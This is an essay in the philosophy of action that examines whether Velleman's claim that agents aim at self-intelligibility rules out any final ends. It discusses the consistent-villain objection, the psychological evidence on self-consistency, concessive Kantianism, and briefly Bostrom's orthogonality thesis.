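# Is an aim at intelligibility compatible with any final end?

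## What it means to say that action aims at intelligibility

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them, and what makes a consideration a reason for doing something. Constitutivists try to answer both questions together by deriving reasons or norms for action from what it is to act, so that anyone who acts is subject to them. J. David Velleman defends a version based on self-understanding. He argues that whatever else people want when they act, they also aim to do what makes sense to them, and that this aim is the source of their reasons. Critics answer that almost any goal, including a cruel or pointless one, makes sense to a person whose self-image fits it. Much of the disagreement is about what "making sense" means and how much this aim contributes in addition to a person's other motives.

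In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman first modeled the idea on a person looking in a mirror. CSLI Publications, in its description of the book, describes the face in the mirror as both trying to see itself and presenting itself to be seen. Similarly, people try to understand their own conduct, and they make this easier by behaving in ways they can understand.

### From a sob to a good cry

Velleman's later book *How We Get Along* (2009) opens with the example of someone who sobs uncontrollably, then collects himself and has what people call a good cry. The grief and its cause stay the same throughout, and the tears are nearly the same. In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) returned to the example to explain what changes. At first the crying merely manifests the grief. Later the person is aware that he is grieving and what about, he sees crying as the thing it makes sense to do,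 and seeing this helps to keep him crying. If he had found nothing to cry about, he would have wondered why he was crying, and the tears would have tapered off. The example depends on this last point because otherwise his self-awareness might merely accompany the crying without helping to sustain it.

Velleman traces the distinctive features of action to this added influence. A person who acts knows what he is doing, chooses between alternatives, can commit himself in advance, and does things for reasons. Something caused the sobbing person to cry, but that cause was not his reason for crying, and whether to cry was not up to him.

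Velleman compares a person acting in ordinary life to a method actor, who really feels the character's emotion and then cries as that character would. People have no script for their lives, so he changes the actor into an improviser. Since the feelings and circumstances are real, each improviser plays himself. Hazlett (2009), in a review also titled *How We Get Along*, notes that the analogy unifies positions in ethics and moral psychology that Velleman had mostly defended before.

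A sob lacks more than a purpose. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, had already argued that a movement can have a purpose without being an action in the full sense. Suppose a child knocks a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you fully realise that it is falling. Then suppose an older child picks up a glass and calls on you to catch it, and you do. Your movement has the same goal both times, but only the second catch is an action in the full sense. Velleman explains the difference by a mechanism with two stages. An inclination toward conscious control first keeps a person from acting on his other motives until he has accepted that he is going to act on them. It then reinforces those motives, because doing what he expects himself to do gives him conscious control.

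In that paper Velleman called the aim autonomy, or conscious control. He later called it self-understanding, but the two are more similar than they sound. He explained in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2004) that the knowledge an agent wants is a description of what he is doing that also explains why he is doing it.

### What the drive adds to other motives

The theory has two levels. Ordinary motives, such as grief, hunger or the wish to save a glass, are on the lower level and supply a person's ends. The drive toward self-understanding is on the higher level and concerns how he acts on those motives. Velleman writes that when a grieving person cries, this drive can reinforce or oppose his grief, but grief remains the primary motive.

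He explained the limits of this drive in his reply to Phil Clark, one of the commentators on *How We Get Along*. A rational agent aims to do things only if they make sense, and he also needs some motive for doing them. He does not try to do as many intelligible things as he can, any more than a rational believer tries to collect as many truths as he can. If someone had no appetites, affections or projects, the wish to understand himself would give him nothing to do. The aim therefore works on ends that come from elsewhere. This already concedes a lot to anyone who suspects that it leaves those ends largely unchanged. Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, makes the related objection that acting in line with an awareness of one's strongest motives does not amount to genuine self-determination.

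Velleman also denies that intelligibility is an end that a person's other ends serve. An end is something an agent has in view as a possible object of his actions, so only someone who is already an agent can have one. The aim that turns behaviour into action must therefore come first. Velleman also rejects the old doctrine that all action aims at the good. He argues that if "good" only means whatever the agent is after, the doctrine picks out no particular aim. If it means something more, the doctrine makes every action well-intentioned, but he thinks people can act for ends they themselves conceive as bad, and he designed his theory from early on to allow for this. His example is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who makes evil his good only in the empty sense that evil is what he has set out to achieve.

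### Belief, soccer and constitutive aims

An aim is constitutive of an activity when nobody can engage in the activity without having that aim. In Velleman's illustration, kicking a ball around a field is soccer only if one is trying to put it in the net more often than one's opponent. A player can try to lose, but then he is trying to fail in an attempt to win, and if he drops the attempt he is no longer playing. Singh's *What's in an Aim?* defines a constitutive aim more generally, as a goal whose pursuit must regulate a behaviour or attitude for it to count as one of that kind.

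Velleman models the aim of action mainly on the aim of belief. Believing that it is raining, assuming it for the sake of argument and imagining it all involve regarding it as true. Velleman proposes that belief differs from the other two in its purpose. A believer is trying to accept a proposition if it is true and not otherwise. This purpose may belong to his cognitive faculties without his ever thinking about it. Evidence then counts as a reason for belief because it indicates truth. Someone with no inclination toward the truth on a topic is not being irrational about it, because he has no beliefs about it to which reasons could apply.

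The theory of action gives intelligibility the role that truth has in the account of belief. Considerations that bear on whether an act would make sense are reasons for or against it, and they apply to everyone who acts, because everyone who acts aims at intelligibility. Velleman calls this a Kantian strategy, since Kant also looked for a standard to which anyone deciding what to do is already committed.

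Velleman defends the parallel by what it would explain, such as how reasons can move a person without depending on his particular desires, but he does not offer it as a proof. In 2004 he loosened it by giving up the attempt to reduce the norms of belief to natural facts about how minds regulate belief. He came to think that people adopt norms such as truth and intelligibility to endorse and refine a process already at work in them. Philosophers also dispute whether such an aim has any real authority over the agent, and Singh is among those who doubt it.

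Another difference between belief and action matters more for the question of final ends. Two people with the same evidence have the same reasons to believe it is raining, because whether it is raining does not depend on who they are. But whether crying makes sense depends on who is crying and whether he is grieving, so two agents in the same circumstances may have quite different reasons to act if their motives and characters differ. Agents who all share a single aim can therefore have reasons to lead very different lives.

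### Making sense as being explicable

Velleman uses "makes sense" as a scientist might use it of a puzzling observation: "What makes sense to someone, theoretically speaking, is what he can explain." A reason for doing something is then a consideration in light of which the agent could explain doing it in terms of his motives and circumstances. People often use the phrase differently, saying that it makes sense to see a doctor when they mean that there is good reason to. If Velleman meant this, his account of reasons would be a tautology, since it would define reasons as considerations in light of which there are reasons for an act.

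Reasons against an action work the same way. Jonathan Dancy, another critic, asked how the theory could account for them, and Velleman replied with the example of a man buying shoes he does not need. The man's awareness that he does not need them makes it harder for him to see why he is shopping for them, so it counts against buying them. Dancy also asked why a victim's screams are not a reason for the torturer to go on, since they let him know that he is causing intolerable pain. Velleman answers that knowing the effects of an act is different from knowing what explains it. This answers the objection as Dancy put it, but it does not obviously help with a torturer who knows that he enjoys causing pain, because the screams would then be part of a good explanation of what he is doing.

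On this view, explaining behavior is still different from justifying it. Parkinson's disease explains why someone trembles but gives him no reason to tremble. A reason must be able to influence the agent, and according to Velleman it does so by making the act intelligible to him. In the case of the glass, the person's reason for reaching out is his recognition that he wants to save it. The desire itself is a motive that could have moved his hand without any reasoning.

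The account is attractive partly because it covers reasons that fit badly into the pattern of means and ends. A man might explain that he is whistling because he is happy, or that he has arrived already because he is punctual. Neither explanation gives a goal, but each makes his behaviour understandable. Velleman admits that many philosophers consider explicability irrelevant to whether an action is correct. One can see why, since a man who knows that he is spiteful may find his spiteful remark entirely explicable, but that does not make the remark correct.

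The man who says he is punctual draws on his self-conception, his picture of his own traits, motives and commitments. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, describes a person's self-image as a record of who he is and what he is like, from his name and looks to his beliefs and personality. It is also the standard for whether he is consistent with himself. This self-image is partly self-fulfilling, since thinking of oneself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make it true. A person who finds a mismatch between his conduct and his self-conception can therefore change either one.

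Velleman cites decades of work in social psychology as evidence that people care about this fit. Experimenters have found that people come to believe what they have been induced to assert, and show emotions they have been induced to attribute to themselves. These findings are decent support for a widespread drive toward self-consistency, but weaker support for the claim that behaviour without the drive would not be action, which no experiment of this sort could settle. The findings also don't favour any particular self-conception, since the drive is toward consistency with whatever self-conception the person has.

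### Explaining an act and telling a story

People also make sense of what they do by placing it in a story, and Velleman has changed his mind about how this relates to explanation by motives and traits. *Moving Stories* (Ward 2019) traces the change. In Ward's example, a man tells himself in the morning that he is now more of a runner than a pub-goer. By evening he is thirsty and tired, but going to the pub would make his self-conception less coherent, so his drive to make sense of himself strengthens his motivation to run. One can describe running as consistent with a trait he has ascribed to himself or as the next episode in a story about turning over a new leaf. Velleman at first thought the two descriptions were equivalent.

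By 2007 Velleman had separated narrative understanding from explanation by motives. On his later view, a story conveys understanding through an emotional pattern in which the beginning arouses a feeling, the middle complicates it and the ending resolves it. A doctoral student may stay with a failing thesis because abandoning it would leave the years spent on it without any resolution, even though quitting would be easy to explain by what he now wants. Velleman concluded that practical reasoning pursues two kinds of self-understanding, which can compete. In 2009 he treated the narrative kind as at least partly optional. Ward disagrees, and thinks that explanation by motives rests on a more basic, emotional grasp of stories.

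The choice between these readings affects how demanding the aim is. A life spent on one unvarying task might be easy to explain by the person's motives and still make a poor story, because it has no complications to resolve. If narrative sense is optional, such a life violates no requirement that applies to every agent. Velleman's claim about all agents must therefore rest on the motives-and-traits reading, which is also the easier standard for a strange life to meet.

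### Ruling an end out and counting against it

Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, separates two theses in *How We Get Along*: that making sense is a constitutive aim of action, and that this fact is a ground of normativity. She rejects the first, arguing that an agent can deliberately act in ways that fit neither her own conception of herself nor anyone else's. If Velleman is right about both, however, the aim might make some final ends impossible. If no agent could ever explain his pursuit of a certain end to himself, nobody could act for the sake of it, and behaviour directed at it would no more be action than the uncontrolled sob is. Alternatively, the aim might only give agents a reason to prefer other ends, while leaving the bad or bizarre ones open to them.

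Velleman's formulations fit the weaker question better. He writes that an agent deciding between courses of action aims at whichever makes more sense. An option that makes less sense can still be available. According to Cambridge University Press's description of *How We Get Along*, he calls practical reasoning "pro-moral" although it does not require moral action. But the comparison between options is based on the agent's existing motives, so one cannot assume that the worse end will always lose.

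The difference matters for a claim about artificial agents that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant agent could have as its only fundamental goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated goals, and he leaves open whether certain goals are irrational in some richer sense. If the aim at intelligibility made some ends impossible for anything that acts, and if highly intelligent systems had to act in Velleman's sense, then some of the combinations Bostrom allows would be impossible. If the aim only counts against those ends,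 an agent could have them, pursue them with great skill and be open to criticism for it, which Bostrom's thesis already permits.

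## The consistent villain, who makes more sense by not reforming

In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy* (2000), Velleman illustrates his theory with a case from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin. A son wants to go on holiday with his friends, expects his father to refuse, and thinks about lying to his parents. If the boy cannot fit the lie into his picture of himself, his need to understand himself opposes it, and Velleman identifies this opposition with the restraint that practical reason places on inclination. If the boy finds a story in which someone like him would tell the lie, that story is a rationale for lying, and his practical reason condones it. Nuttin thought some people would have no difficulty finding such a story. So if two boys want the same holiday equally, the one who is already comfortable with deceit has more reason to deceive.

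The main objection to Velleman extends this result from one lie to a whole life:

1. An agent has more reason to do whatever he can better explain doing, given his motives, traits and circumstances.
2. For nearly any end, there could be an agent who wants it, knows that he wants it, and has no trait, value or commitment that conflicts with pursuing it.
3. Such an agent can explain serving that end better than he can explain neglecting it.
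4. He therefore has more reason to serve it than to neglect it.
5. Since this holds for cruel and pointless ends as well as decent ones, the aim at intelligibility does not by itself favour any end over another.

The second premise is weaker than it may look, because the villain's self-conception has to be true of him. The premise doesn't imply that anyone could come to have any end, or that a person can acquire one just by describing himself differently. Velleman points out that a man who tells himself "I'm leaving" will stay in his office if his motives for going are too weak, which Velleman counts as weakness of will. Similarly, a timid man's belief that he is ruthless does little to make him act ruthlessly. The villain in the argument correctly believes that he is ruthless.

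The step to the conclusion is more questionable. Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, observes that all agents could share the aim of self-understanding while what serves it still depends on desires they happen to have. In that case, no reason would hold for every agent. But Clark adds that Velleman's "pro-moral" claim could still be true, because people who start with different desires might, under long pressure to understand themselves, develop desires that favour acting morally. If so, the aim gives a settled villain no reason to stop but could still make such villains rarer, and Velleman's defence depends on that possibility.

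In *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (2018), Kenneth Walden raises a more general form of the worry by asking whether a requirement to live in agreement with one's nature as an agent excludes anything at all. Critics of constitutivism suspect that its defenders start with a thin kind of agency that nobody can escape, then draw their conclusions from a richer kind that people could do without. Velleman seems less exposed to this charge than most, because wanting to understand what one is doing is a fairly thin condition, but that also gives him less to draw conclusions from.

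At the end of his 2000 paper, Velleman acknowledges that a moral philosophy built on self-consistency still needs to explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest, given that one will act as one thinks. He refers readers to *Practical Reflection* for an attempt at this explanation.

### Reforming out of character

Rees argues that people with some vices would not make more sense, either to themselves or to others, if they reformed, and that a person may make more sense by becoming more vicious. The point about others matters because Velleman relies on people's need to be understood by one another to connect his theory with morality. If a villain's neighbours also find him easier to understand as he is, that need does not push him towards reform.

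An invented case shows how this might happen. A landlord cheats his tenants, and they have learned to expect it. Occasionally he forgives someone a month's rent, which surprises both him and them. He could remove the puzzle by becoming generous, but then most of what he has done for twenty years would look strange to him, and the tenants would wonder what he was up to. Or he could stop forgiving rent, which would change only one small habit and let everyone know what to expect.

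Growing worse might even make the villain's conduct more fully his own. Velleman finds an early version of his theory in the work of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who wrote in 1951 that people disown behaviour that conflicts with their concept of themselves, saying afterwards, "I didn't know what I was doing." Velleman takes Rogers to mean that people experience behaviour as intentional action only when it has been made to fit their self-conception. Suppose a man who thinks of himself as gentle sometimes loses his temper with his children. He could become a better agent by learning to control it, or by accepting that he is a bully and bullying them deliberately. This is consistent with Velleman's view, since he never claimed that full agency is always a good thing, but it does mean that someone can become more of an agent without becoming a better person.

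Hazlett finds a conservative tendency in the theory. On Velleman's view, practical reason never requires people to change in ways that would make no sense given their present self-conceptions, because they would then be acting inauthentically, on a false idea of what they were doing. Velleman himself accepts that if people cannot make good and honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles, they should not give those roles up. Hazlett thinks the theory would seem to treat a committed racist the same way if sharing a drinking fountain with people of the race she despises makes no sense to her. He leaves open whether this counts against the theory.

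The theory does leave the racist some room to change. Hazlett notes that it implies only a rational pressure against changing, and that Velleman allows people who are trying out a new way of life an initial period of pretence. She could drink from the fountain as if playing a part until it came naturally. But she would need some motive to begin, and if her contempt is wholehearted, the aim at intelligibility doesn't supply one. The same pressure would also protect a good custom, since segregating fountains would make no sense in a town where everyone has grown up sharing them.

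The racist is not an ideal test of the main objection, though. Racists usually hold false beliefs about the people they despise, and her self-conception might not survive if those beliefs were corrected. A defender of Velleman could then say that she misunderstands herself, since the facts she thinks her contempt responds to don't exist. The objection is strongest when the example is someone who makes no such mistake.

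Dancy's torturer can be such a person. Velleman's answer to Dancy, that the effects of an act do not explain it, works well for a frightened conscript who tortures a prisoner because an officer is watching. The conscript learns nothing about his own motives from the screams, which if anything make his conduct harder for him to understand.

A sadist is different, because he learns from the screams that he is getting what he enjoys. Velleman requires a reason to cite something that moves the agent before the reason itself has any influence. The sadist's enjoyment meets this requirement, so the screams count as a reason for him to continue. If the agent in Dancy's example is a sadist, the example fairly illustrates what the theory permits.

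### The lazy man who condemns laziness

Velleman replies that few people are as unified as the villain in the argument. In *How We Get Along* he considers a lazy man who also condemns laziness. This man is not fully intelligible to himself. His laziness is a good explanation of why he is still on the sofa at noon, and so may seem to give him most reason to stay there, but his low opinion of idlers makes it puzzling that he hasn't got up. If he got rid of the laziness, his life would be simpler and easier for him to understand.

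In her commentary for the 2014 symposium on the book, Tamar Schapiro gives an example that helps Velleman here. She imagines sitting down to grade papers and finding an hour later that she has only browsed the web, answered emails and shopped. She would naturally say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" She would not say this after an hour of steady grading, even if her efficiency surprised her. Velleman replied that this was precisely what he had in mind.

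The example works best for someone who is surprised by the lapse. A man who has been lazy for thirty years and knows it will not be bewildered to find himself on the sofa. He could have predicted it, and he can explain it by his laziness. He may well be ashamed, but he can be ashamed of something he understands perfectly. So the conflict in Velleman's example probably harms the man's intelligibility less than it harms him in other ways.

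Rees finds another gap in Velleman's argument. The man could also end the conflict by keeping his laziness and giving up the ambitions it frustrates. Velleman, she notes, assumes that he either can't do this or would make less sense if he did than if he overcame his laziness. She doubts that overcoming an acknowledged vice is always the most intelligible way out, and she seems right. If he is fifty and has never finished anything, dropping the novel he has been planning since college may be much easier to explain than suddenly writing it. A villain with a troublesome conscience could likewise end his conflict by losing the conscience instead of reforming.

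Velleman describes a character that would suit the lazy man better, but this afternoon the man has to act with the character he has. Given that character, staying on the sofa may still make most sense, in which case Velleman seems committed to saying that he has most reason to stay there. This is a strange result even by the standards of philosophers who base all reasons on what the agent wants. They can say that the man cares more about his ambitions than about his rest, so by lying there he is failing to take the means to his own ends. Similarly, an addict's craving makes it easy to explain why she takes the drug, even if she hates the craving.

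Justin D'Arms raises a parallel difficulty about amusement, using the example of a man who laughs at a feeble story because he is attracted to the woman telling it. D'Arms thinks the laughter is entirely intelligible, even to the man himself, but the next day the man realises that the story wasn't funny by his own standards. D'Arms suggests distinguishing the considerations that make a response understandable from the narrower set that make it appropriate. The day on the sofa seems to need the same distinction, because it is exactly what one would expect of the man there, even though by his own standards he should have got up.

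Velleman concedes that a person can get stuck. Reforming takes effort, and making an effort is out of character for a lazy man. He may therefore be in what Velleman calls a "rational dead end," where he would make more sense to himself as a hard-working man, but the effort of becoming one doesn't make sense for him now. This is a serious concession, because even an agent who disapproves of his own vice, and would understand himself better without it, may have no reason to start reforming. A villain with no scruples isn't even in a dead end, because he wouldn't make more sense to himself as a different kind of person.

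### Ten periods of a blackmailer's life

An example with made-up numbers helps show what these replies achieve. Suppose we could score how well a person understands his own conduct during a period, from 0 for complete bewilderment to 1 for complete understanding, and then add up the scores for ten periods. Nobody actually measures intelligibility this way.

A blackmailer has scruples that sometimes spoil his work. While the conflict lasts, he scores 0.6 in each period. If he reforms, he first spends two periods at 0.2, because honest behaviour fits almost nothing he knows about himself, and then settles at 0.9. If he drops his scruples, he has one uneasy period at 0.5 and then also settles at 0.9. A second blackmailer, who never had any scruples, scores 0.9 from the start.

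| Course | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted blackmailer stays conflicted | 10 × 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Conflicted blackmailer reforms | 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Conflicted blackmailer drops his scruples | 1 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Blackmailer without scruples carries on | 10 × 0.9 | 9.0 |

Velleman is right that conflict gives the first man a reason to change, since either change is better than staying as he is. But he does better by losing his conscience than by giving up blackmail. The second man has no conflict to escape, and if reform put him through the same two bad periods, his total would fall from 9.0 to 7.6.

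Both changes lead to the same score of 0.9, so which one ranks higher depends on how long the transition takes and how low the score is during it. A third man, brought up kindly, might have drifted into blackmail a year ago to pay a debt. His scruples run deeper than his villainy. Giving up blackmail might take him one period at 0.5, while silencing his conscience might take three at 0.2. Over ten periods, reform would total 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6, and dropping his scruples only 0.6 + 6.3 = 6.9. So the aim favours reform for some wrongdoers, namely those who are already mostly decent.

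The example also reproduces the dead end. In the first period alone, the original blackmailer scores 0.6 by staying as he is, 0.5 by starting to drop his scruples and 0.2 by starting to reform. If he always does whatever makes most sense at the moment, he never changes. If he considers the first two periods together, he becomes worse, because dropping his scruples totals 1.4, against 1.2 for staying as he is. He has to consider the first five before reform beats staying as he is, by 3.1 to 3.0.

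Adding up the scores is generous to Velleman's reply. He denies that a rational agent tries to do as many intelligible things as he can, so it isn't obvious why a more intelligible life later should count for the agent now. But without some such sum, a simpler life later gives the lazy man no reason to get up.

Giving the blackmailer more time doesn't put reform ahead either, because dropping his scruples stays exactly 1.0 ahead however many periods one adds. Velleman would need settled villainy to be harder to understand from the inside than settled decency. With the figures in the table, reform would come out ahead only if the hardened blackmailer scored below about 0.79 in each later period, and the man who never had scruples would have to score below 0.76.

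Velleman expects a shortfall of this kind because he thinks people understand themselves more easily when they share a way of life with others who understand them too. But Walden remarks in *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (2018) that making sense to oneself looks at first like something a person can do alone. Rees's vicious agents also pose a problem for Velleman, since other people would not understand them any better if they reformed.

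### Acting up to a label

The objection is more than a logical exercise if people live down to a bad opinion of themselves. Velleman found this idea in Prescott Lecky, an American psychologist whose book *Self-Consistency* was published posthumously in 1945. Lecky wondered why some intelligent pupils never learn to spell despite years of extra lessons. He proposed that they had at some point accepted the suggestion that they were poor spellers, and then misspelled words to be true to themselves. He thought that an honest person refuses to steal for the same reason. Velleman considers this exaggerated, since a wish for consistency is unlikely to be the main cause of either behavior, but he would like to believe that it is one of the causes.

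The evidence is better for flattering labels. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) repeatedly told one group of elementary school pupils that they were tidy and another that they ought to be tidy. At first, both groups littered less than before and less than a control group that heard nothing on the subject. But the children told that they ought to be tidy improved only moderately and then went back to littering as much as the control group, while those told that they were tidy showed a sharp and lasting drop. The researchers found a similar difference in arithmetic between children told that they were skilful and motivated and children told that they ought to be.

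Being told that you ought to be tidy may sound like an accusation, so the experiment might only have compared praise with criticism. Grusec and Redler (1980) tried to rule this out. They got children who had won marbles in a game to put some in a bowl for poor children. They then praised some for giving, told others that giving showed they liked to help people, and said nothing to the rest. Among eight-year-olds, praise and the label increased later gifts of marbles equally, but only the label made a difference when the children could give away coloured pencils. Neither treatment affected five- and six-year-olds, and both worked equally well on ten-year-olds. Grusec and Redler supposed that the youngest children did not yet understand the idea of a lasting trait, and that the oldest could draw the conclusion about themselves without help.

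Eisenberg and colleagues (1987, 1989) added some support for this explanation. They gave children prize coupons and induced some of them to donate part of what they had won, to see whether a first gift would make a second more likely. The first gift had this effect only among children old enough to understand that traits are stable. Among those children, the effect was stronger in those who scored higher on a separate measure of how much they cared about consistency.

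All of these labels are pleasant. Velleman acknowledges that the children may have been trying to earn a compliment, in which case the experiments would show a wish to think well of oneself, not a wish to make sense. Kraut's 1973 study used the labels "charitable" and "uncharitable", but Velleman mentions it only in his notes, where he lists it among studies open to the same explanation. The notes also cite findings by Gorassini and Olson (1995) against the view that doing a small favour leads people to do larger ones by changing how they see themselves.

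Separating the two motives requires people who act in line with a bad opinion of themselves. Aronson and Carlsmith (1962) looked for them with a fake test. They asked people to pick out the schizophrenics from sets of photographs actually taken at random from a Harvard yearbook, so the experimenters could report any score they liked. They told some people that they had failed repeatedly and then suddenly begun to succeed. When allowed to redo the last set, these people changed more of their answers than people whose scores had been steady, as if they preferred consistent failure to an improvement they couldn't explain.

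This result would be excellent evidence for Lecky's account of the poor speller if it were reliable, but other researchers have reproduced it only intermittently. The psychologist William Swann suggested that this is because people act to confirm a view of themselves only if they are fairly sure of it, and a few minutes of false scores on an unfamiliar task may not make anyone sure. The most persuasive replication, by Maracek and Mettee (1972), found the effect in people who already held a low opinion of themselves with some certainty. Swann's experiments show that people with a poor opinion of themselves tend to choose partners who share it and to remember feedback that confirms it, but not that they go on to behave worse. Velleman concludes that this research does not clearly demonstrate a drive toward self-consistency.

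If Swann is right about certainty, laboratory experiments will tend to underestimate the effect in a consistent villain, who has been sure of what he is for years.

Experiments on emotion give Velleman clearer support, and the conduct they involve is unflattering. Zillman, Johnson and Day (1974) had someone provoke each subject and then made the subjects exercise hard. Those who had to wait longer before they could retaliate did so more intensely than those who could retaliate soon after exercising. The researchers' explanation was that people who had just stopped exercising attributed their arousal to the exercise, while those who had waited mistook what remained of it for anger and acted accordingly.

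A second experiment, by Cantor, Zillman and Bryant (1975), tested the explanation using sexual arousal. They first established that, for a time after exercise, the body is still excited but people no longer recognize the exercise as the cause. People who saw erotic material during that time reported more arousal than those who saw it earlier or later. Berkowitz and Turner (1974) manipulated how angry people believed they were with a particular person. This changed how severely they punished that person, but not how they treated a third party.

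Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1986) also found that suggesting to people a description of what they were doing could lead them toward either altruism or selfishness. Their subjects completed a dull clerical task and then a questionnaire, which suggested either that they had been helping others, such as the experimenter, or that they had been serving themselves, such as by earning extra credit. They were then offered a choice of future experiments. Those who had thought of the task only in terms such as making marks on paper were the most open to suggestion. They preferred a further chance to help if the questionnaire had mentioned helping, and a further chance to get ahead if it had mentioned getting ahead. Vallacher and Wegner concluded that egoism and altruism arise from similar processes, and Velleman accepts that this process can lead to immoral as well as moral behaviour.

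The drive can also change how a person sees what he has already done. In an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), people finished a tedious task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next subject that it was enjoyable. Those paid $20 still thought the task was tedious, while those paid $1 came to believe that they had enjoyed it. On Velleman's reading, $20 seemed to them enough to explain the lie and $1 did not, so the second group revised their view of the task until their behaviour made sense. Similarly, a man who can't explain something cruel he has done might decide that he is a hard man, or that the victim deserved it. Either belief would make his next cruelty easier to explain.

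Together, the experiments make it fairly plausible that people act in line with bad labels as well as good ones, though there is little evidence that this holds for bad character traits. If good labels work better, the most likely reason is that people enjoy thinking well of themselves. That wouldn't help Velleman much, because a wish for self-esteem is an ordinary motive that some agents might lack, and a villain who is proud of his villainy can satisfy it without changing.

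## The unkind husband and the Mafioso, who have reasons to do wrong

A man may have no reason to stop being cruel and still be at fault for being a man with no such reason. Velleman develops this thought in "Willing the Law", an essay of 2004 that he reprinted in *Self to Self*. Kant held that immorality is a failure of reason. Critics object that some people have perfectly good reasons, given what they want and who they are, to do wrong. Velleman tries to agree with the critics about these people's reasons while remaining a Kantian of a sort, and to do this he separates two propositions that Kant accepts:

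1. Anyone who does wrong is irrational, because a perfectly rational agent always does the right thing.
2. Every wrong act is irrational, because the balance of valid reasons always favours the right act.

Velleman keeps the proposition about the agent but drops the one about the act, and he calls the resulting view concessive Kantianism. On this view, a murderer may correctly follow the balance of his reasons when he kills, but he is irrational in having such reasons. Velleman says he is tempted by the view, though he aims more to explain it than to defend it.

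### The husband who does not care

Velleman borrows his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone tells a man that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife. The man asks what the reason is, and the speaker replies that she is his wife. The man answers, "I really do not care," and nothing else the speaker tries makes any difference. Williams concludes that, as things are, nothing in the man's motives gives him a reason to be nicer.

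Kantians usually reply that the husband has the reason anyway and is irrational because he fails to respond to it. Velleman supported this reply in earlier work, but here he concedes that the husband may have no reason to be nicer, because a person's reasons seem to depend on his circumstances and psychology, and nobody can guarantee that these will favor what is right. The concession is easy to make if reasons are what make an act intelligible, since kindness may be the last thing that would make sense coming from this man. But Velleman adds that a man with no reason to be nice to his wife is "an irrational sort of man to be."

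A person can be irrational even while doing what his reasons favour. Some people are irrational because they lack the ability to weigh reasons or the disposition to follow them, but others reason perfectly well with a set of reasons that makes deliberation nearly impossible. Velleman imagines someone who aspires to both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. Years of hard choices may have made him an unusually good deliberator, yet there is something irrational about clinging to two goals he can't reach together.

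Velleman suspects a similar conflict in Williams's husband. Even a strict Kantian doesn't think that two people must be nice to each other merely because they are married. But when couples lose their reasons for being nice, they have usually lost their reasons for staying together too. This man stays, presumably for some reason, yet treats his wife as one might treat a stranger or an enemy. His commitment to the marriage gives him a reason to give up his hostility, and his hostility gives him a reason to give up the marriage. Velleman argues that a reason for abandoning a project also weakens any reasons that come from that project. The man's commitment and hostility therefore undermine each other and leave him stuck, so he isn't ignoring reasons he already has.

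### Who is to blame for a bind

Velleman needs to explain why being stuck is irrational as well as unpleasant. He proposes that every agent has a project that doesn't come from his particular motives, the project of coping with whatever reasons they give him. Someone who made no attempt to deal with the considerations for and against an act would not be treating them as reasons. Every agent therefore has this project, just as every soccer player aims to win, and deep conflict among his ends hinders it. A wish to achieve one's ends together could not take the project's place, because it would be just another motive, and a man who doesn't care about his wife might not care about this either.

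This fits well with the aim at intelligibility. A husband who is both committed and hostile could explain staying by his commitment or leaving by his hostility, but whichever he does, his other attitude makes it puzzling.

Calling the husband irrational may still seem to blame him for having a hard problem. Velleman answers by comparing action with belief. He likens reasoning to solving simultaneous equations, because the answer has to fit every reason at once. If a detective's two reliable witnesses contradict each other, her equations have no solution. She is unlucky but not irrational, and ignoring one witness would defeat her purpose of finding out what happened. The husband, by contrast, can change his equations, because they come from his own motives and circumstances. Changing those may be the right answer to his question about what to do.

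He probably also helped to write them. Velleman supposes that he ignored signs of trouble, avoided decisions and made bad compromises. This is less convincing for someone whose family raised him for a life of crime, but Velleman puts more weight on the future. It is up to the man to get out of his bind, however he got into it.

He can't get out at once, because changing one's character takes time. His personality and situation determine his reasons at any given moment. He is responsible for those reasons only because his choices have shaped his personality and situation over the years and will go on shaping them. It seems to follow that some conflicts are nobody's fault. A nurse whose patients need her on the night her son falls ill has conflicting reasons, but she could hardly have arranged her life to avoid the conflict.

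### Laws that one can repeal

Kant makes people responsible for their reasons in a much stricter way. On his account, anyone who acts for a reason wills the principle of acting that way for that reason as a law for every rational agent. Velleman takes this to mean that agents give their reasons force in the same decision those reasons are supposed to guide, and he can't see how the reasons could guide it. Someone who makes an option correct by choosing it could just as easily have made a different option correct, and such lawmaking looks to him like "an empty exercise in self-congratulation."

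Critics have long complained that Kant's Categorical Imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one can will as universal laws, governs the form of a person's choices but leaves their content open. Velleman doesn't think this problem, known as empty formalism, is a serious one for the Imperative as a test of morality, because we can still use it to judge whether a proposed act is permissible. But a woman with a free Saturday has hundreds of permissible options, and she needs a reason to choose one.

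Velleman finds a small area of life in which people seem to create reasons at will. A man who wants to overeat may let himself do it because it is Tuesday, since he can accept overeating on Tuesdays but not every day. But his rule only excuses overeating, without requiring it.

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, supplies some of the missing content with the notion of a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and from which she draws reasons. Someone who thinks of herself as Susan's friend has a reason to act when Susan is in trouble, and someone who thinks of herself as a citizen has a reason to do what the law requires.

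In a symposium on Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people can repeal the laws they make for themselves. "There's not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of," he wrote. If a woman can stop being Susan's friend whenever Susan becomes a nuisance, the friendship hardly obliges her to do anything.

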